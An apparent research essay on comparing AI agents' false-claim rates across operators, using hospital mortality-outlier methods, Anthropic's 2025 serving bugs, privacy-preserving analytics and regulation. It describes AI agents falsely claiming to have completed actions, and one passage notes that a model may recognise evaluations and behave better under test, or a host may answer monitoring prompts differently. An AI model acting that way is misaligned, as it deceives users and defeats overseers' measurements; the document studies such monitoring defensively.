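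The second bug was a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers from 25 August. Affected models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but not Bedrock or Vertex AI.

The third was a fault in software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. It was supposed to find the most probable next words but sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A temporary fix from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the fault until Anthropic removed that fix in late August. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and may have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It depended on unrelated details, such as which calculations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

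Anthropic's tests, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to find and reproduce. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

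Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. Running them there matters because a test on a correctly configured server would have missed the routing bug.

### A thought experiment: a funnel plot by platform

Anthropic did not publish the data needed for a funnel plot, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the false-claim rate was normally 0.5% and doubled when a request went to the wrong kind of server. Suppose also that the standard came from July, before the bug. The table shows how many requests each platform would have needed for an 80% chance of exceeding the upper 99.8% limit.

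| Platform and period | Misrouted requests | O/E ratio | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, early August | 0.8% | 1.008 | 48 million |
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 1.16 | 130,000 |
| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1.0018 | 950 million |
| Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 1.000004 | over 190 trillion |

A plot by platform could plausibly have revealed the worst hour but probably not the first three weeks. Other reasonable choices of method would have made even the worst hour easy to miss. If the standard had been the average of all platforms in that hour, and Anthropic's own service had handled 80% of the requests, its ratio would have been only 1.03. With the earlier allowance of τ = 0.10 for ordinary differences, a ratio of 1.16 would not have been an outlier however many requests there were.

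Dividing the data by type of server would have worked much better. Short requests on the long-input servers would have had a ratio of 2, which can be detected with only about 4,500 such requests. When 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, that many would have accumulated after about 560,000 requests in total, instead of 48 million. But someone would have had to record which server answered each request and think of comparing the server types. The real numbers needed would also have been higher, because follow-up requests went to the same server, which would have concentrated the false claims among fewer users.

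The second bug suggests counting a different outcome, unexpected characters. Thai characters are normally so rare in answers to English questions that a modest number on one platform would have stood out. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before it releases changes.

A small fixed-prompt test could easily have missed the routing bug at first. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about one in five sets of 200 independent test requests would have contained no misrouted requests.

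### What a fixed set leaves out

Requests sent directly to a host don't include an operator's instructions, tools or users, so they wouldn't have revealed the July 2025 fault in Grok's instructions on X. An investigator could send the requests through each operator's finished product instead, but the same requests wouldn't make sense for both an airline's agent and a pharmacy's agent. Replaying a flagged operator's own requests is a better way to investigate that operator.

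A statistical difference may also be harmless, as the missing space shows. When Gao and colleagues compared hosts on programming problems, their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the hosts' accuracy differed. Conversely, two hosts could give indistinguishable answers to every test request and still differ on the rare requests that trigger a serious fault. It therefore makes sense to also count a specific kind of misbehaviour, such as false claims, in the answers used to compare the distributions.

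Another problem, which Chauvin and colleagues point out, is that a host could identify monitoring requests and answer only those consistently. A stream of requests containing just the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing their prompts from real conversations.

The model itself may recognise a test even if the host is honest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better under evaluation could make few false claims on fixed prompts and many in ordinary use. This would distort the measured rate at every host, but not necessarily the comparison between hosts. A host that garbles its inputs would still give different answers, but fixed prompts could miss a tendency to misbehave only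 with real users, and miss it at every host. Live traffic is better for finding that kind of fault, but it brings back the problem of case-mix.

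## From a flag to a cause: how often outliers are real

Live traffic from 200 operators will keep producing outliers, and a developer needs to know how many of them are likely to have a real problem. The most useful evidence comes from English hospitals, because their regulator followed up its alerts and recorded the results.

### What followed the alerts

Spiegelhalter reports that the regulator handled 85 mortality alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. Its staff first checked whether a hospital trust's data recording, or patient characteristics that the adjustment had missed, could explain the alert. They took up only 42 of the 85 with the trusts, whose replies adequately explained many of them. In 2009–2010, about 30% of alerts led to an improvement plan.

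Cecil and colleagues examined 204 later alerts, which Imperial College London's system had sent to trusts between 2011 and 2013. The regulator asked trusts to investigate 154 of them, and in most of these investigations the trust reread patients' notes, typically those of 24 patients. Trusts found care that could have been better in 69% of the investigations and coding problems in 50%, often both together. They blamed an unusual case-mix alone in only 2%. In 38 investigations (25% of the investigations and 19% of all 204 alerts), trusts thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes.

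The 69% is hard to interpret. Staff who reread the notes knew about the alert and were looking for problems, and nobody reread notes at trusts without an alert. Cecil and colleagues mention an earlier review that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled, so a search like this might find problems almost anywhere. An action plan is also weak evidence of poor care. Trusts wrote action plans in 28 of the 48 cases where they had not identified a problem with care, although many of those plans may have concerned coding.

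Trusts reported problems with care in 52% of cases when they had several alerts for the same condition within a year, compared with 75% for single alerts. There were only 27 groups of repeated alerts, so the difference may not be reliable. Repetition rules out chance, but a flaw in the case-mix adjustment could also cause repeated alerts.

### Why some inspections should be random

Unlike the alerts, the regulator's inspections included a comparison group. Each trust declared whether it met a set of national standards, and the regulator checked these declarations against routine data. It inspected the 10% of trusts that seemed most likely to have undeclared failures, along with a random sample of the others. In 2006, inspectors found undeclared failures in 26% of cases at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the randomly selected ones.

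The random inspections show that the risk scores doubled the chance of finding a failure. Without them, nobody could have told whether the 26% meant that the scores worked well or that a quarter of all declarations were wrong and the scores were useless.

They also give an idea of how many wrong declarations the scores missed. Suppose that trusts made 1,000 declarations, 100 of them at high-risk trusts. At the rates above, 26 of those 100 would be wrong, as would 117 of the other 900. More than 80% of the wrong declarations would therefore be at trusts not scored as high-risk. When a random inspection found a problem, the regulator used that case to choose better data for the next round.

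A developer that investigates ten flagged operators a month could add ten chosen at random and give reviewers all twenty without revealing which are which. If the reviewers find badly written instructions about as often in both groups, bad instructions are probably not causing the flags. Random selection also makes an investigation less of an accusation, since any operator may be chosen.

### Do high death rates mean bad care?

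Lilford and Pronovost argue in *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* that overall death rates are too poor a guide to quality even for choosing which hospitals to investigate. Most patients who die in hospital would have died even with good care, they argue, so the few preventable deaths are hard to detect. According to a calculation they cite for heart attacks, even if some hospitals always followed the rules of good care and others never did, this would explain only half of the observed variation in death rates.

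*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* cites a model by Girling and colleagues, in which a hospital's mortality ratio predicts preventable deaths poorly if they make up less than 15% of all deaths. The model sets an upper limit on the share of the variation in mortality ratios that preventable deaths can explain:

Share explained ≤ (p² × v²) / [m² × (1 − R²)]

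Here p is the proportion of deaths that are preventable. The rate of preventable deaths varies between hospitals with a coefficient of variation v, and the overall death rate with a coefficient of variation m. R² is the share of the variation in death rates that case-mix adjustment explains. With plausible values of 6% for p, 0.4 for v, 0.2 for m and 0.8 for R²:

(0.06² × 0.4²) / (0.2² × 0.2) = 0.072

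Preventable deaths would then explain at most about 7% of the variation. Of the hospitals flagged for having the worst 2.5% of mortality ratios, no more than about 9% would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths, and the rest would be false alarms. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the 9% would rise to about 30%.

*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether hospitals with higher mortality ratios had a larger share of avoidable deaths. Experienced doctors read the notes of 3,400 patients who had died at 34 English trusts, and judged that 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable. Where the mortality ratio was ten points higher, the avoidable share was only 0.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7. If bad care had caused all the extra deaths, the avoidable share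 would have been about 8 percentage points higher. The doctors often disagreed about which deaths were avoidable, which could have made the link look weaker than it was, but probably didn't hide one that strong.

Rereading notes is therefore an imperfect test too. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticised a government plan to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. An even split would give each of the country's 141 acute trusts about 14 reviews. At the rate Hogan and colleagues found, each trust's sample would contain an average of half an avoidable death.

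Which hospitals are flagged can depend on the method used to calculate death rates. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian et al., 2010) compares the results four companies got by applying their own methods to the same data on 2.5 million hospital stays in Massachusetts. In 2006, 28 hospitals had a higher death rate than expected under at least one method, and 12 of these had a lower rate than expected under at least one other. The companies used very different rules for which patients to count, and included between 28% and 95% of the stays. A developer could calculate each operator's O/E ratio under several reasonable rules for excluding conversations and place more trust in flags that appear under all of them.

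### A reason to look, not a verdict

Defenders of these measures reply that a flag is only a reason to investigate. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), which introduced England's official mortality indicator, recommends using the indicator with other information to identify hospitals that may need investigation. Spiegelhalter likewise distinguishes between an exploratory stage, when an alert prompts a planned follow-up, and a confirmatory stage, when carefully checked data can be used as evidence in a formal review.

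The reply has some merit, because a screening test can be useful even if most of its flags are false. In Girling's model, a flagged hospital could be nearly four times as likely as a random one to be among the worst for preventable deaths, which may justify reading some of its case notes.

Lilford and Pronovost accept this argument in principle, but object that an official investigation is itself a sanction and that investigators who expect to find faults usually do. They suspect that other hospitals would have looked as bad as Mid Staffordshire under the same scrutiny, though they don't call it blameless. The defenders' reply therefore works only if the first steps after a flag are inexpensive, private and as likely to clear the hospital as to incriminate it.

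False claims by an AI agent are a better measure than deaths in one respect, because every false claim is a failure. Lilford and Pronovost make a similar exception for bloodstream infections that patients catch in hospital, since the quality of care strongly influences them. But the model would make most of its false claims under any operator, so those caused by a fault local to one operator are again a small part of the total.

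They prefer to measure what staff do, such as whether patients receive anticoagulants before a hip replacement, because a bad result then shows what to fix. The equivalent for a refund agent is the share of refund confirmations that follow a successful call to the payment system. A developer could measure this alongside false claims, at least where operators log tool calls.

### How many flagged operators have a fault?

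The positive predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged operators that really have the problem. To calculate it, suppose that each of the 200 imaginary operators has 50 expected false claims a month. Ten operators have a local fault that raises their rate by 50%. Another 20 have O/E ratios that are 50% too high because of misleading data, such as careless task labels or subject matter that confuses the judge. The other 170 are ordinary.

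| | Flags at the upper 99.8% limit | Flags at the upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local fault (10 operators) | 5 | 9 |
| Misleading data (20 operators) | 11 | 18 |
| Ordinary (170 operators) | Under 1 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 31 |
| Share of flags with a local fault | 33% | 29% |

Only about a third of the flags point to a local fault, and stricter limits hardly help. They remove false alarms caused by chance, but misleading data can produce the same O/E ratio as a real fault. Checking the data helps much more. If a check clears 90% of the flagged operators with misleading data and mistakenly clears 10% of those with a fault, about six flags remain at the 99.8% limit, and about 80% of them point to a local fault.

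These results depend on the numbers of faulty and misleading operators, which are invented. A developer could estimate the real numbers by following up on flagged operators and a random sample of operators.

### The order of investigation

Hospital investigators also begin with the data. Mohammed and Stevens describe a "pyramid" of explanations that the Australian state of Queensland uses when a hospital's death rate is high. Data questions form the base, and investigators move up towards the quality of care only when the evidence justifies it. Mohammed and others had published a similar plan in 2004, with five levels: data, case-mix, resources, the process of care and the individual doctor. In this order, investigators do the easier checks first and consider last the explanation that would do the most harm if it were wrong.

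Data problems can distort comparisons in surprising ways. Mohammed and Stevens recall an analysis of children's heart surgery in which Oxford had high mortality. The national database was missing some cases, and Oxford may have looked bad partly because its own records were good. In *Variation and improving services*, Love and Ehrenberg (2014) describe New Zealand districts that seemed to differ greatly in how many patients they discharged from emergency medicine. Some hospitals had recorded the same kind of patient under general medicine, and combining the two categories changed the pattern considerably.

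For an AI operator, the order could be:

1. **Logs and judge.** People label a sample of the operator's conversations without knowing about the flag, and check that the logs are complete.
2. **Case-mix.** The analyst labels every operator's tasks with the same classifier and recalculates the expected count.
3. **Instructions and tools.** The investigator compares them with those of operators doing similar work, and looks for tool errors in the logs.
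4. **Host.** The investigator sends fixed prompts to the operator's host and to a trusted copy of the model.
5. **Model.** The investigator gives the operator's requests to an unrelated model to see whether they cause the same trouble.

The check on the judge has to come first because most of the later tests rely on it. The order of the other checks is more flexible than in a hospital. A fixed-prompt test takes little effort, so there is little reason to delay it. The check on the model comes last because the other operators use the same model.

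Breaking the count down by task and tool before investigating also helps, because an operator's excess may come entirely from one type of refund. Lilford and Pronovost similarly point out that quality differs more within hospitals than between them.

### Experiments that a hospital cannot run

A hospital can assign patients to treatments at random, but it can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point or replace all its staff for an afternoon to see what changes. An investigator can do the equivalent of both with an AI system. Nobody appears to have published such an investigation across operators, so the three designs below adapt ordinary experimental methods.

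In a replay, the investigator sends the operator's past requests to a copy of its deployment and to a reference deployment, which has standard instructions, well-tested tools and a trusted host. Because the requests are the same, case-mix cannot explain a difference between the two. The investigator must simulate the tools, or each replay would issue the refunds again. Long conversations are harder to replay because a customer's next message depends on the agent's last answer. The investigator can replay only the opening request or have another model play the customer, but either choice makes the test less realistic.

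If the two deployments behave differently, the investigator can swap one component at a time. For example, giving the copy standard instructions shows whether the operator's instructions are necessary for the fault. The opposite swap, adding the operator's instructions to the reference deployment, is also worth making.

Replacing parts of the flagged deployment can give a different answer from adding those parts to the reference deployment. Suppose an operator tells its agent to confirm that each request is complete, and its refund tool sometimes fails without an error message. Only the combination causes false claims. Replacing either the instruction or the tool removes the fault, so each looks like the whole cause. Adding just one of them to the reference deployment has no effect, but adding both reproduces the fault. The operator could then choose whichever repair is easier.

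The third design randomly assigns two versions among real users. Random assignment balances the case-mix, including characteristics nobody has thought to record, so the analyst needs no expected counts. Assigning users is better than assigning single conversations, because a returning user could otherwise get both versions. This design measures the effect in ordinary use, which a replay cannot do, but it is slow when outcomes are rare. Detecting a fall in the false-claim rate from 0.6% to 0.375%, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, takes about 15,000 conversations with each version.

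### Working through operator B

Operator B from the case-mix example had 60 false claims in 10,000 conversations, when 37.5 were expected. An investigator could replay those 10,000 requests on a copy of B's deployment and on the reference deployment, using the same judge for both. The table shows roughly how many false claims the judge would count in each replay if one explanation accounted for the whole excess.

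| Explanation | Copy of B | Reference | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 38 | 38 | B's later months also average about 38 |
| The judge misreads B's subject matter | 60 | 60 | Human labellers find only about 38 |
| B's requests are harder than their labels suggest | 60 | 60 | An unrelated model also does worse on them than on other requests with the same labels |
| Input-triggered fault in the model | 60 | 60 | An unrelated model has no extra trouble with them |
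| B's instructions | 60 | 38 | Standard instructions reduce the copy's count to 38 |
| B's tools | 60 | 38 | Standard tools reduce it to 38 |
| B's host | 60 | 38 | Moving the copy to the reference host reduces it to 38 |

Three different explanations predict 60 in both replays, so an investigator who had not checked the judge might report the judge's misunderstanding of B's business as a fault in the model.

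One replay on each deployment is not enough, because a difference between 60 and 38 is only about 2.3 standard errors. With ten replays on each, the same average difference would be about seven standard errors. The real difference may be smaller, though, because the earlier shrinkage estimate for B was only about 51.

Another month of live data would be less informative, because a single month's count could easily fall between the two forecasts: 51 false claims if B's excess is partly real and 38 if it was all chance.

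Now suppose the copy averages 52 false claims and the reference 38, and standard instructions reduce the copy's count to 39. B's instructions are then the likely cause. B could rewrite them and test the new version on a random half of its users, but with 10,000 conversations a month, confirming the improvement would take at least three months, and longer if the true difference is smaller than the original one (60 versus 37.5). Since the replays are already evidence that the instructions are the cause, B could reasonably give the new version to all users at once and use its later counts as a weaker check.

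### What a flag can justify

The Department of Health's *Detection and management of outliers* (2011) gave English clinical audits a timetable for handling outliers. It covered periodic comparisons of organisations, not continuous monitoring or comparisons of individual doctors. An audit team had ten working days to check its own data and analysis. If the result still stood, the team had five days to send the hospital's lead clinician all the relevant data, and the clinician had 25 days to report errors or offer an explanation. The team then had 30 days to review the reply before it contacted the chief executive. Results naming the hospital were published after that.

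The guidance did not require proof of bad care before publication. A hospital remained an outlier if accurate data still put it outside the limits, even though the Department of Health acknowledged that nobody can rule out differences in case-mix. Publishing without proof seems defensible for a public health service, where patients have an interest in the results. Doing the same for AI operators would be riskier, because an operator's excess may come from the developer's own model.

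The full timetable could take 85 working days, or about four months. If B's excess were real and lasted that long, its customers would receive about 90 more false confirmations than expected. Some precautions therefore make sense before anyone knows the cause. For example, B's agent could be required to show a transaction number whenever it confirms a refund.

The consequences for an operator could increase with the evidence:

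| Evidence so far | What it can justify |
|---|---|
| A flag | Private checks of the logs, labels and judge, and reading a sample of conversations |
| An excess that remains after those checks | Telling the operator, asking for an explanation and adding temporary safeguards |
| Experiments that identify the cause | Requiring a repair from whoever controls the cause: the operator, the host or the developer |
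| A proven local fault that the operator will not repair | Restricting the operator's access to the model, or a public warning |

Severe outcomes need a faster response. If an agent has deleted a customer's records, the operator should suspend its ability to delete anything while the investigation continues.

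## Who can see across operators, and what they may share

All these comparisons require someone who can see, or at least count, the conversations of many operators. An operator can check whether its agent's refunds were really paid, but only for its own customers. A developer or host may handle requests for thousands of operators without access to any of their payment records.

| Party | Requests and instructions | What happened afterwards | Denominator |
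|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Yes, unless contracts forbid keeping them | Rarely | Conversations on its own service |
| Developer of open weights run elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Third-party host | Yes, within its privacy rules | Rarely | Its own customers' conversations |
| Regulator | Only what it can legally obtain | Reported incidents | Usually not |
| Shared registry | Whatever members submit | Yes, if members add it | Members' cases only |

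Even a developer that keeps its weights secret may see only part of how its model is used. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that developers whose models run on its Bedrock service have no access to customers' requests or the models' answers. The rules also vary by model and can change quickly. Earlier AWS documentation listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as available only to customers who agreed to share data with the developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and does not pass it on.

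For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, so a reviewer could not check the rest for missed cases. AWS keeps this traffic to detect abuse by customers, not to count a model's false claims.

The developer of an open-weight model sees nothing by default, because others run the model on their own machines. It may not know how many operators there are. Moonshot could test other hosts of its Kimi models because they sell a public service, but it could not test a company that runs Kimi privately.

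### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues gathered opinions on such obstacles for NIST, the American standards agency. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops, one for 33 federal officials, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people. They also reviewed 87 papers. They catalogued problems but did not test any monitoring method or set a standard.

Participants described poor sharing of information between developers, hosts and operators. Some of the reasons are legal. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Companies also have little incentive to share, because much of the information is commercially valuable and disclosing it could expose them to lawsuits.

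Another complaint was that each use of AI needs its own measures. One participant said that inconsistent definitions prevented their organisation from building monitoring tools for a whole platform. Inconsistency is a serious problem for a broad outcome such as "gave a good answer", which means different things at an airline and a pharmacy. It matters less for false claims, because an agent that says it took an action that isn't in its tool log makes the same kind of error at either company.

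### Showing totals instead of conversations

Participants also worried that monitoring could invade users' privacy. One response is to let a model read the conversations and show people only the totals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's version in *Clio*:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
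3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

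Clio could help estimate how common false claims are in each type of task, but its privacy rules prevent comparisons between operators. Clio removes any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts, so if an operator uses a single account, a group containing only its conversations is removed, however many there are. Anthropic also promises that these analyses never examine a specific customer's behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues treat information that identifies a 15-person business as private, and their published results leave out business customers.

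Anthropic's safety team uses Clio under different rules. Its analyses have no minimum group size and include some traffic from businesses that build on Claude, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The team found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the usage rules. Comparing customers is therefore technically possible, but a developer's policies and contracts must also allow it.

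Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they could not check whether Claude had categorised conversations correctly.

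Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will name a problem even when nothing went wrong if the question requires one for every conversation. A question about false claims would therefore need "none" as a possible answer. The studies again left out business customers. Anthropic counts linking a recognisable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm. It also plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which would protect users better but make small groups even harder to study.

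Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layered protections of this kind can still leak private information, and it disputes that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks.

### The price of privacy for small operators

*Clio*'s protections have no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) instead uses differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any single record can affect the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies the method to requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) goes further and describes a system in which the company providing the service never sees unaggregated data.

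Such a guarantee would make comparisons of operators less precise, mainly for operators with few expected false claims. A common way to protect a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8. This raises the standard error from 7.1 to 7.6 for an operator with 50 expected false claims, and from 1.4 to 3.2 for an operator with 2.

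Protecting a person who has several conversations takes more noise. If one user could have up to ten conversations, each with a false claim, the noise must be ten times as large. The average operator's standard error then becomes about 29, so even if its false claims doubled from 50 to 100, the increase would be less than two standard errors.

Minimum group sizes also affect small operators most. Suppose a developer releases only figures based on at least 1,000 conversations. It would publish nothing about an operator with 400. It could publish an overall figure for an operator with 10,000, but if that operator's work divides evenly into 20 types of task, each type has only 500 conversations, so the developer could not release the breakdown that outsiders would need to adjust for case-mix.

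A group of 25 operators with 400 conversations each would meet the minimum, but if one operator's false claims tripled from 2 to 6, the group's total would rise only from 50 to 54.

### Operators that leave no data

Other operators are missing because their contracts forbid the developer or host from keeping conversations. These "zero data retention" contracts appeal most to organisations with strict privacy obligations, such as banks and hospitals, so the missing operators probably do different work from the rest.

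Suppose the 200 operators all have the same number of conversations. The 50 with these contracts make false claims in 0.8% of conversations, and the other 150 do so in 0.4%. The true overall rate is 0.5%, but the developer sees 0.4%, and collecting more data from the same 150 operators will not correct the error. Without any assumption about the missing quarter, the developer can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.3% and 25.3%.

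Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, make a related criticism of research on AI's health effects. They compare relying on AI companies' usage data to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Calculating a rate per conversation requires data from all the operators, or a representative sample of them, but not data on people who never use AI.

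Changes in contracts can also look like changes in behaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later offered eligible customers a temporary exemption while it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. If the 50 missing operators in the example all became visible on 1 January, the measured rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.5% although no agent had changed. An analyst should therefore follow a fixed group of operators over time.

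A better solution may be to collect counts without keeping conversations. For the customer-service example, the analyst needs only four monthly numbers from each operator: the number of short conversations, the number of long ones, and the number of false claims in each group. The judge could check each conversation before the system deletes the text. OpenAI is testing a similar approach to misuse, called Private Safety Processing. Axios reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal while preserving zero retention. A warning about suspected misuse doesn't include the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate a rate, but the same approach could in principle produce monthly counts.

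Someone would still have to check the judge by reading a sample of each operator's conversations, perhaps on the operator's own systems. Customer-controlled storage could make this easier if contracts allowed it.

### Shared records in medicine

Medicine has come closer to collecting the necessary data. MedLog, the log format that Noori and colleagues tested, has nine fields for each use of a model, including its version and the person or program that used the model.

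The largest of the four trials took place at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, where an Epic model predicted which patients would miss their appointments. Over eight months in 2025, MedLog collected 2,914,264 records on 791,319 patients. The model was not very accurate overall, with a c-statistic of 0.65. That figure did not show that the model underestimated how many evening appointments patients would miss. It predicted 31.7%, but they missed 58.5%.

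Only 2,122 records, or 0.07%, were for evening appointments, so such a gap would have been easy to overlook in a smaller collection. Noori and colleagues suggest that the model did not suit the different mix of evening patients. Women's health made up 42.2% of evening appointments but 5.9% of the others. Records linked to weather data also showed that patients missed more appointments during severe weather, when the model's c-statistic fell by up to 0.08.

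A trial in intensive care in Bern, Switzerland, shows how leaving out inconvenient cases can hide a problem. A model that estimated patients' risk of organ failure gave lower estimates the longer it had been since their last laboratory test. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average estimate was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Earlier research had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded cases with missing measurements, where the problem was likely to be worst.

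The four trials used four different models, so they do not compare operators of one model. A hospital can adopt MedLog by itself, but comparisons between hospitals would require AI suppliers, record-system suppliers and health systems to agree on shared interfaces.

The American College of Radiology launched its Assess-AI registry in 2024 so that hospitals and clinics could compare an imaging model's results with those of other sites using identical or similar products. According to AHRA, an association of imaging managers, participants submit the model's outputs with patients' identities removed, along with the radiologists' reports and details of the scans. The registry is the closest working precedent for comparing operators of one AI model, although its models interpret scans rather than hold conversations.

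The registry is still small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join. In 2026, the American College of Radiology approved recommended practices for imaging AI and published the registry's technical design.

Four health systems are too few for some of the methods described earlier. If an analyst treats each as one unit and estimates overdispersion from all four with the multiplicative method, no adjusted Z-score can exceed 2, however bad one of them is. The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard, because radiologists who see the model's answer before writing may repeat its mistakes. Sites where this happens more often will seem to have a more accurate model.

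### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some of the necessary data collection, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions. An agent that handles refunds would not normally count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as the system is in use. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider must then report these incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days.

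Most of this has yet to take effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the law postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit decisions, until 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that deadlines for other high-risk systems moved to 2028.

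Data collected under the EU AI Act may not reach anyone who can compare operators. The Act's "provider" is often the company that built the finished product, not the developer of the model inside it. If 200 companies build high-risk products on one model, each may collect its own data in its own way. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they can report only the incidents they learn about.

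American states have also focused on serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, requires incident reports too.

None of these laws requires operators of the same model to count the same outcome with the same judge and report how many conversations they had, so none produces rates that anyone could compare across operators.
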